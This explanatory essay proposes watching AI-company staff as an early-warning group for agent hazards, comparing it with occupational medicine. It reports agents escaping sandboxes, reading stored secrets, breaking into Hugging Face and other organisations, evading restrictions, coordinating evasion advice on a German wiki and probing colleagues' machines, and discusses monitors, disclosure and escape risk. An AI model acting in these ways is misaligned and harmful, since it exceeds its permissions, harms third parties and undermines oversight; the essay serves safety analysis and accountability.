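*Internal use* is the use of a model by its developer's staff, often before public release. The best evidence of how long this period before release lasts comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and on 20 July the model was still available only inside the company. Staff therefore had a head start of at least two months, and probably longer, since someone must have used the model before the announcement.

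The gap can also be short. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the model's risks in March, when the public had already been using it for weeks.

Whether two months is long enough depends on the harm. An agent that deletes the wrong files does so within hours, so a few weeks of staff use may well reveal the problem. If relying on agents weakens a skill over three years, customers will have lost almost as much of it as staff have by the time anyone notices.

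People outside the company sometimes get early access too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers and some early customers work with models that have fewer safeguards than the released versions.

### How much heavier?

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's staff with its customers in June 2026. They used logs from Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work, and from ChatGPT, which people mostly use for conversation. They measured output in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

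| | OpenAI staff | Business customers | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output that came from Codex instead of ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week | 89% | 33% | 36% |
| Codex users who gave agents reusable instructions during a week | 96% | 30% | 26% |

At some point during the week, 28.6% of the staff had at least five agents working at the same time. On 11 June, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents, working in parallel, ran for a total of about 71 hours a day, roughly 28 times the median.

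All six researchers, including two paid contractors, worked for OpenAI, which sells Codex. This conflict of interest probably matters little here, because the figures come from logs and the gaps are so wide. Anthropic's staff are heavy users too. The company's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code added to the company's software at more than 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

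Hours of use are only a rough measure of exposure, as years in the division were at Lathrop, because an agent that drafts contracts all day can do less damage than one that spends ten minutes on a live server. Johnston and colleagues counted hours and tokens, not what the agents had permission to change. Protection also varies. In August 2026 Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intended.

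Heavy use has also spread to nearly everyone at OpenAI, which makes its effects harder to study. Whorton could compare men who had handled DBCP with men elsewhere in the same plant. A similar comparison was still possible at OpenAI in January 2026, when engineers already got more than half of their AI output from Codex but legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Legal and recruiting reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. By June, Codex accounted for more than 90% of use in almost every department, leaving few people for an unexposed comparison group.

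### What do the companies record?

AI companies keep more detailed records of exposure than factories have. Their computers log what each agent does, and OpenAI can match usage to an employee's job. AINews describes an automated system at OpenAI that has reviewed tens of millions of records of coding agents at work inside the company and flags unwanted behaviour within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others that they had missed or not reported. Doctors who were supposed to report occupational asthma also missed cases or did not report them.

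Anthropic has monitored its internal coding agents since at least April 2026, and in August it extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. This is a form of hazard surveillance. The logs record the agents' behaviour in great detail but contain almost nothing about the health or skills of the people instructing them.

### What OpenAI learned from internal use

OpenAI's account of 20 July is the closest parallel so far to the discovery of a hazard in an exposed workforce. The company had designed the model behind the geometry result to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's existing evaluations, the tests developers run before people use a model, did not reveal how this one would behave. The company first used the model internally, in a limited and monitored way, and found that it was much more persistent than earlier models when something blocked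 its way.

In an exercise based on a public programming contest, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It got around the restrictions on internet access and submitted them to the contest's public website, following the contest's own rules. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and kept trying after a security check blocked it. It disclosed this in its comments to the user.

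OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to a result that isn't. The monitor can halt the work and ask the user to review it. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the account.

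OpenAI had a great advantage over a chemical manufacturer because it could test its new safeguards by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The Louisville plant could not have rerun the same workers' twenty years of exposure to test a new ventilation system. OpenAI reran the model in some of those situations before restoring access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

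Still, the replays used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so they provide little evidence of whether the safeguards would catch a new kind. OpenAI also does not report how many people used the model, for how long, or how many failures occurred. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a failure rate or use a few weeks without failures to set an upper limit on the risk.

### Harm to the company's own systems

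On 19 July, the day before that account appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own computers. They did so during automated evaluations of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security weaknesses, not while helping staff with ordinary work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

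Staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and found agents going online without permission. On 27 June on-call staff traced an alert from a security tool to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

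The warning was on record before anyone understood what it meant, as with the Osaka printers' abnormal liver tests. OpenAI's staff were close enough to the hazard to notice it early, but this did not lead them to stop it.

### Harm to outsiders

The same agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran their own programs on 41 of its servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the systems of another company's customer and a user account at a third company.

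*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own records, covering 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs hit the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In these exercises, the model was asked to break into a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a contractor's set-up had given it access.

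In the incident that Anthropic first considered the most serious, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used information from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

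Anthropic had kept these evaluations separate from its own sensitive systems and its customers' data. This protected the company well from its agents, but it did not protect three organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Similarly, a factory can keep the air in its workrooms clean by venting fumes towards its neighbours.

The word "exposed" is therefore slightly misleading for staff in these cases. They ran the evaluations and held the records, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Individual runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), praised the company for searching its records and publishing quickly, but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic later admitted that its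 work on monitoring internal agents had left out evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors.

### A fourth case, and a second explanation

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records, which the company found while collecting material for METR in August. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system and read personal information about one person.

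Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the systems as simulated. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on rerunning sections of the incidents with the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the harmful software, still took harmful actions when Anthropic made it clearer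 that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic turned what it found into new tests. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Those percentages may not apply outside a simulation, but the exercise lets the company check later models for a fault that its earlier tests missed.

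### The posts on a German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents made about 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. They were taking tests that involved looking things up online, and they used the site to share answers and advice on getting around restrictions with each other.

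A volunteer moderator was the first person known to have noticed the agents' posts, and treated them as spam. Willison, a programmer who examined the data, dates the moderator's first clean-up to 2 June, nine days after the agents started posting in earnest. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day.

OpenAI did not tell the public. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of the deleted pages, and the company acknowledged the episode a day later. It said it had traditionally treated unwanted model behaviour as a question to be described in research publications, and had seen the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented.

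Some employees apparently knew much earlier. Unnamed staff told Reuters that they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Volunteers have since looked for similar posts elsewhere and believe they have found agents' traces on at least 14 sites, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026). Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and many remain unconfirmed.

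### Who noticed, and who told the public?

| Incident | Earliest known sign | Who noticed | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | OpenAI, during monitored internal use and testing | OpenAI, 20 July |
| Hugging Face break-in | Late May | Security teams at both companies | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Anthropic, searching old records in July | Anthropic, 30 July |
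| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, after finding a missed batch in August | Anthropic, in its later assessment |
| Posts on the wiki | May | A volunteer moderator, 2 June | Outside researchers, 4 September |

These delays are short for occupational disease but very long for events that a computer logged as they happened. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the evidence in its files the whole time.

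The victims did not reliably detect the intrusions either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and helped to stop it. But Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed anything, so a company that waited for complaints would not have learned of those intrusions from them.

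In four of the five rows, the public learned of the problem from the developer, so the list probably leaves out incidents that a developer found and did not disclose. The wiki episode would have been one of these if outsiders had not been able to recover the agents' posts. On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what the company will disclose in future.

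### What do agents do to the staff who use them?

None of these incidents injured an employee. Staff themselves might suffer slower, more ordinary harms. They may lose skills they no longer practise, rely on work they have not properly checked, or find the job more stressful or lonely. Staff could be a sentinel population in the strict sense for these effects, because the effects would appear first in the people exposed.

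The evidence is thin. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people at length and studied logs from Claude Code, its programming agent. It found that AI was radically changing the work and that staff felt both hope and concern. It also found, which is relevant to over-reliance, that people were using Claude outside their own expertise, for example when security staff had it analyse unfamiliar code. This is useful, but people are least able to spot mistakes in that kind of work.

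In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then its newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll is evidence of how much staff depend on agents, but not of whether this has harmed them.

The staff comments that Anthropic published are more suggestive. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, and called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A third felt on good days that "nothing I do matters", and on bad days, when everything broke, had "no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company chose which few remarks to publish, so they cannot show how common such feelings are. But the discovery at Lathrop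 also began with remarks at work, and the investigators learned from them what to measure.

Nobody has yet tested AI company staff for lost skills as directly as a sperm count tests for reduced fertility. Researchers would have to test how well the same people work without AI, before and after long use, and compare them with people who use it less. Surveys cannot settle this, because someone who has lost a skill may not know it until the agent is unavailable.

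Usage logs are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often, and cites this as evidence that Claude's code has improved. The code probably has improved, but the logs would look the same if staff were checking it less carefully.

### How far does the parallel hold?

Developers' staff fit the exposure conditions for a sentinel population quite well. They get new models weeks or months early, use agents much more than most customers do, and leave excellent records of that use. But there is no known illness to trace to agents. Creech and Johnson at Louisville started with sick men and worked back to the substance. Nearly everything known about the hazards of agents comes instead from records of dangerous things agents did, which are more like a factory's spill log than its medical files.

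Incident records can still protect people, and the companies have used theirs to change both models and safeguards. But the records are evidence about the agents and the places where they run, not about how using them affects people. The records of Anthropic's models breaking into other organisations would have been just as informative if none of its staff had been at work at the time.

Some hazards will not show up in the developers' records before release. Staff are mostly skilled, know how agents fail, and set them a narrower range of tasks than millions of customers will. OpenAI writes that some unknown problems will inevitably appear only once models are put to the full range of real-world uses. In one case, the public served as the sentinel population for experts. In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's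 intentions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

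## Could AI company staff serve as a deliberately watched sentinel group?

The comparison with occupational medicine raises the question of whether a developer could give a new model to its own staff and monitor them according to a plan before anyone else gets it, instead of waiting for reassurance from the public's first weeks of use. OpenAI's July account of its long-running model describes a similar practice but doesn't propose making staff a sentinel group.

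### What limited use can find

The best argument for a watched group comes from that account, in which OpenAI argued that test conditions never quite match real use and that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The model that posted its contest results on a public website took an hour to find a way around its restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up. A ten-minute test would probably have shown no difference between them.

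Staff will use new models anyway, and the companies already log what agents do, so watching staff for harm adds little to their exposure. It can also reveal harm quickly. Suppose a company's 3,000 staff each give agents 20 tasks a day, or 60,000 in total. If a new model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, there is a 95% chance that it will happen to at least one staff member within five days. If the company instead released the model straight to a public that runs 10 million tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times on the first day.

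The company could then withdraw the model from everyone within hours. Goodrich's workers could not give back the vinyl chloride they had breathed.

But a company that wants to use its newest model has a reason to describe that use as monitoring, much as the lead industry preferred blood tests to cleaner air. The monitoring is worthwhile only if its results can stop the company from using the model.

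### Whom and what to enrol

A workable group would include everyone who gets a model before its release: programmers, recruiters, lawyers, contractors and any customers with early access. Occasional users matter because they most resemble the public. Everyone should join before receiving the model, since nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards.

As well as people, the register would need to list every evaluation and training run in which an agent can take actions, including those run by contractors. Enrolling people is not enough, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking automated tests and no employee was directing them.

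For each task, the log should record the model version, the kind of task, how long the agent ran, which safeguards were on and what the agent had permission to change. Hours alone would not show how much damage the agent could have done.

The companies already have most of this information. They also use staff opinions as evidence, sometimes those of very few people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a finding about model capabilities, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If none of 16 randomly chosen people reports a problem, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still have it.

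### Which events count?

The organisers should define serious events before they look at any data, or they will be tempted to fit the definition to whatever they find. A short list could work like the SHE(O) list, where a single case is enough to start an inquiry. It might include an agent entering a system without permission, exposing private data, destroying someone's work, disabling a monitor or hiding what it has done. Staff would also need a way to report anything odd that is not on the list, as French doctors have for new diseases.

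The developer should not be the only one to judge severity. When OpenAI replayed its model's failures with new safeguards, it rated every action the safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, without a good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it could stop on that machine, but the command timed out. Neither did much harm, and OpenAI's rating may be fair, but an outsider might reasonably count the second as a serious near miss because it ended well by luck. The log should record what an agent tried to do separately from the damage it caused.

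Part of such a system already exists at OpenAI. Under the disclosure framework the company adopted in September 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case for its safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish cases within six business days if they are ready, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

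The first six reports include near misses, which can serve as warnings without anyone being hurt. For example, OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model's summaries of its own work included instructions to ignore developer messages.

The framework is voluntary, though, and the company makes every decision under it. Complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. The posts on the German wiki involved a third party, so OpenAI could probably have put them on that track, even though the wiki's owner and users most needed to know.

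Legal duties do not fill the gap either. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. Rules that apply only after a breach or serious harm will leave out most of the near misses that a sentinel group should collect.

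### Making a comparison group

Agents are now so common at OpenAI that few staff could serve as an unexposed group. A company can still compare a new model with the previous one by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of its staff immediately and to the other half two weeks later.

In the invented company, each half runs 300,000 tasks in ten working days. Suppose the old model gets around a restriction once in every 10,000 tasks, or 30 times, and the new one does so 60 times. If the two models were equally likely to do this and the events were independent, the new model would account for 60 or more of the 90 events only about one time in 1,000. Investigators at Louisville and Osaka did not have evidence this clean, because nobody had assigned the exposure at random. Serious events would be too rare for this method, so it has to rely on minor ones.

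Researchers would need a longer comparison to measure effects on the staff themselves. They could test how well people work without AI help when they join and every six months afterwards. They should also keep testing those who leave, since people who found the work unbearable may leave first.

### Who reads the records?

The readers should be outsiders who understand the technology and have nothing to gain from a clean result. Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and do not depend on it for money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto METR's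 reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited arrangement with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the part closest to a sentinel programme. Six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate, among other things, whether models try to undermine the controls on them during internal use. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain type, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.

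Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the non-profit research group's six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the models a sentinel group would be using, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

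NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, whose group exposed the wiki posts, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The lack of Slack access matters because the Lathrop men found their hazard by comparing experiences at lunch, and at a software company much of that talk happens on Slack.

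No single company's staff is very large, so pooling results would help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that rivals will cooperate to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from agents inside the companies. A standing programme would need the same counts from each company every month.

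### What a finding sets off

The company should write down how it will respond to serious events before the watch begins. After one serious event, it might stop that kind of task for all staff within an hour, preserve the logs, and tell the evaluators and any victims the same day. After a second event of the same kind, it could withdraw the model from everyone. Staff would get it back only after the company had replayed the failures with a fix in place and the evaluators agreed that the fix worked.

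Both companies have shown they will stop some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI committed to pause one type of training for two weeks.

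These were much stronger reactions than the Goodyear workers' urine tests ever produced. But the companies chose them after the event, and a company that was short of money or behind its competitors might do less. In late September OpenAI proposed a firmer approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety case before they continue any major training run of this type. Its guidelines include investigations of incidents. If that became a binding rule, an unexplained event would hold up training until someone had investigated it. The guidelines are early, and OpenAI is still working on a framework.

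### What staff are promised

Staff should know what the log records and who can see it, and managers should not use it to rate staff performance. Anyone who stops using a model on a doctor's or evaluator's advice should keep their pay, as under the lead standard. Staff also need to be able to tell the evaluators in confidence what they have seen.

That last promise is the hardest to find at present. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock explains that the law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, to law enforcement or to someone inside their company. It does not protect those who go to the press or a private organisation, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. Staff who reported to an outside safety group would therefore not be protected, because it is a private organisation.

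The question became urgent in the week around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to such a group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Nobody outside knows exactly what they shared, but some of it reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's computer systems, so the company may have had good grounds. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence that letting AI companies police themselves is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, but the worry is sound even if the dismissals were justified, because colleagues who saw them will probably be more careful about whom they talk to.

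Embedded evaluators could solve this without a new law, because a company can authorise its staff to tell them anything relevant to safety. OpenAI's current terms do not go that far. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also prevent it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The Lathrop men, by contrast, could send their samples to a doctor chosen by their union.

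### Sixty days without a serious event

Suppose the invented company does all this, and nothing serious happens for 60 days, during which its 3,000 staff run 3.6 million tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 1 in 1.2 million tasks. If the public runs 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about eight serious events a day.

Whether eight serious events a day is tolerable depends on what counts as "serious". That figure is also the most favourable reading of the record, because the calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, that the staff's tasks resemble the public's, and that somebody would have noticed any serious event.

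Tasks at a software company are often nearly identical. Thousands of them may involve the same code, tools and permissions, so if one is safe, most of the others will be too, and they add little information. A fault in a shared tool would also cause repeated failures. If serious events tend to come in runs of ten, the 3.6 million tasks count as only about 360,000 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to 1 in 120,000, or about 83 events a day among the public.

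The mix of tasks weakens the result further. Suppose 90% of the staff's tasks are coding, compared with 20% of the public's, and 1% of the public's tasks are of a kind that staff never attempt, such as managing an elderly parent's medicines. Even if every task is independent, the limits are very different:

| Kind of task | Staff tasks in 60 days | Highest rate not excluded | Public tasks a day | Public events a day at that rate |
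|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.24 million | 1 in 1.08 million | 2 million | 2 |
| Other tasks that staff do | 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 7.9 million | 66 |
| Tasks that staff never do | 0 | No limit | 100,000 | Unknown |

If one in every 1,000 tasks in the bottom row went badly wrong, the public would suffer 100 serious events a day, but staff would see none of them because they don't do those tasks. Another million coding tasks would not reveal the problem, so the company would learn more by asking some staff to spend an afternoon a week on the tasks they don't currently do.

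These limits assume that the monitors detect every serious event. That is optimistic, because Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four break-ins now known. If the monitors detect only half of all serious events, every limit doubles.

### Unlike the public, and soon out of date

Staff can often stop an agent's mistake before it spreads. As with the healthy worker effect, the absence of problems among them is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with a beginner. Including recruiters and office staff helps somewhat. A second watched group of ordinary customers who agree to take part would help more. They could get the model after staff and before the general public.

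A sentinel group of staff could help detect harms that happen when people use a model honestly, but not deliberate misuse. Employees are very unlikely to use their company's model to run a fraud or design a weapon, and if one did, it would reveal little about how often strangers would try. Developers have to look for misuse by hiring people to attempt it and by watching for it after release.

A solvent stays the same for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months. A clean record for one model is only weak evidence about the next, so the company has to start counting again with each new model. If the invented company brings in a new model every 60 days, no model's record among staff can rule out a rate below 1 in 1.2 million.

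Findings about failures apply better to later models, because a developer can turn the failures into tests and run them on every new model. Slow effects on people may also depend little on the model version. Someone who has let models write all their code for three years has probably lost some skill, whichever models they used.

### The employer holds the evidence

In the vinyl chloride case, manufacturers withheld animal results from NIOSH for more than a year under a secrecy agreement. An AI company has even more control, because it owns the log and the monitor that searches it, and it employs the staff. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show roughly how much outsiders can find out.

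Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The three METR researchers had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic argued, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples omitted from the public version also suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

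So the outsiders could find flaws in the argument but could not check the facts it relied on. Better access has solved only part of this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more and could publish their main conclusions freely. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, but readers can't see the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models.

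The numbers a sentinel group most needs to publish are not very sensitive. The number of staff enrolled, the tasks they ran, the events in each category and the share of past events that the monitors caught would do little to help a rival build a model. OpenAI published none of the first three for its long-running model. A company could release them monthly, have an evaluator confirm that they match the logs, and keep the details of its technology secret.

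### Careers and shares

Staff may not want to find problems, because many own shares in their employer that could lose value if a model is delayed, and their next job may depend on a reference. Anthropic does not allow evaluators to hold its shares, which implies that owning shares can affect judgement, and there is no reason to think staff are unaffected.

Yet staff do raise concerns. Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These employees were speaking against their own financial interest, which makes them more credible. But nobody knows how many of them there were or what each had seen. A sentinel programme would ask everyone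 the same few questions in confidence every month and compare the answers with the logs.

The logs reduce the need to rely on employees' candour. OpenAI's automated monitor has already found incidents that employees missed or did not report. But the people who configure the monitor and decide what to do about its alerts still have shares to lose, so an evaluator should check a random sample of the tasks it passed as harmless.

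### When the first case is the catastrophe

All the occupational discoveries depended on early cases that were small compared with the harm they warned of. Four men died at Louisville, and the response protected many thousands. Watching AI company staff would not help if the first serious event were itself a catastrophe, such as an agent permanently escaping its developer's control, because there would be no earlier case to learn from.

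Near misses offer a partial answer, because a programme that acts on small violations has some chance of preventing a large one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been going online without permission for weeks, and staff had seen some of the signs. It is unknown whether the worst failures would give similar warning, particularly if a model could hide its intentions until it was able to succeed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to take control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

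Keeping a model inside the company does not avoid the danger either. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and Anthropic told Axios that this would not make a model safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for some kinds of misbehaviour, use inside the company is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than use by customers. Unlike a reactor cleaner's cancer, which could not spread to the rest of Louisville, the harm done by an agent with access to a developer's code and computers could reach far beyond the building.

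Before a developer enrols staff as a sentinel group, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough for them, using tests and containment that do not depend on their experience with it. If the developer cannot show that the model is safe enough, it should not give staff the model, however closely it plans to monitor them.
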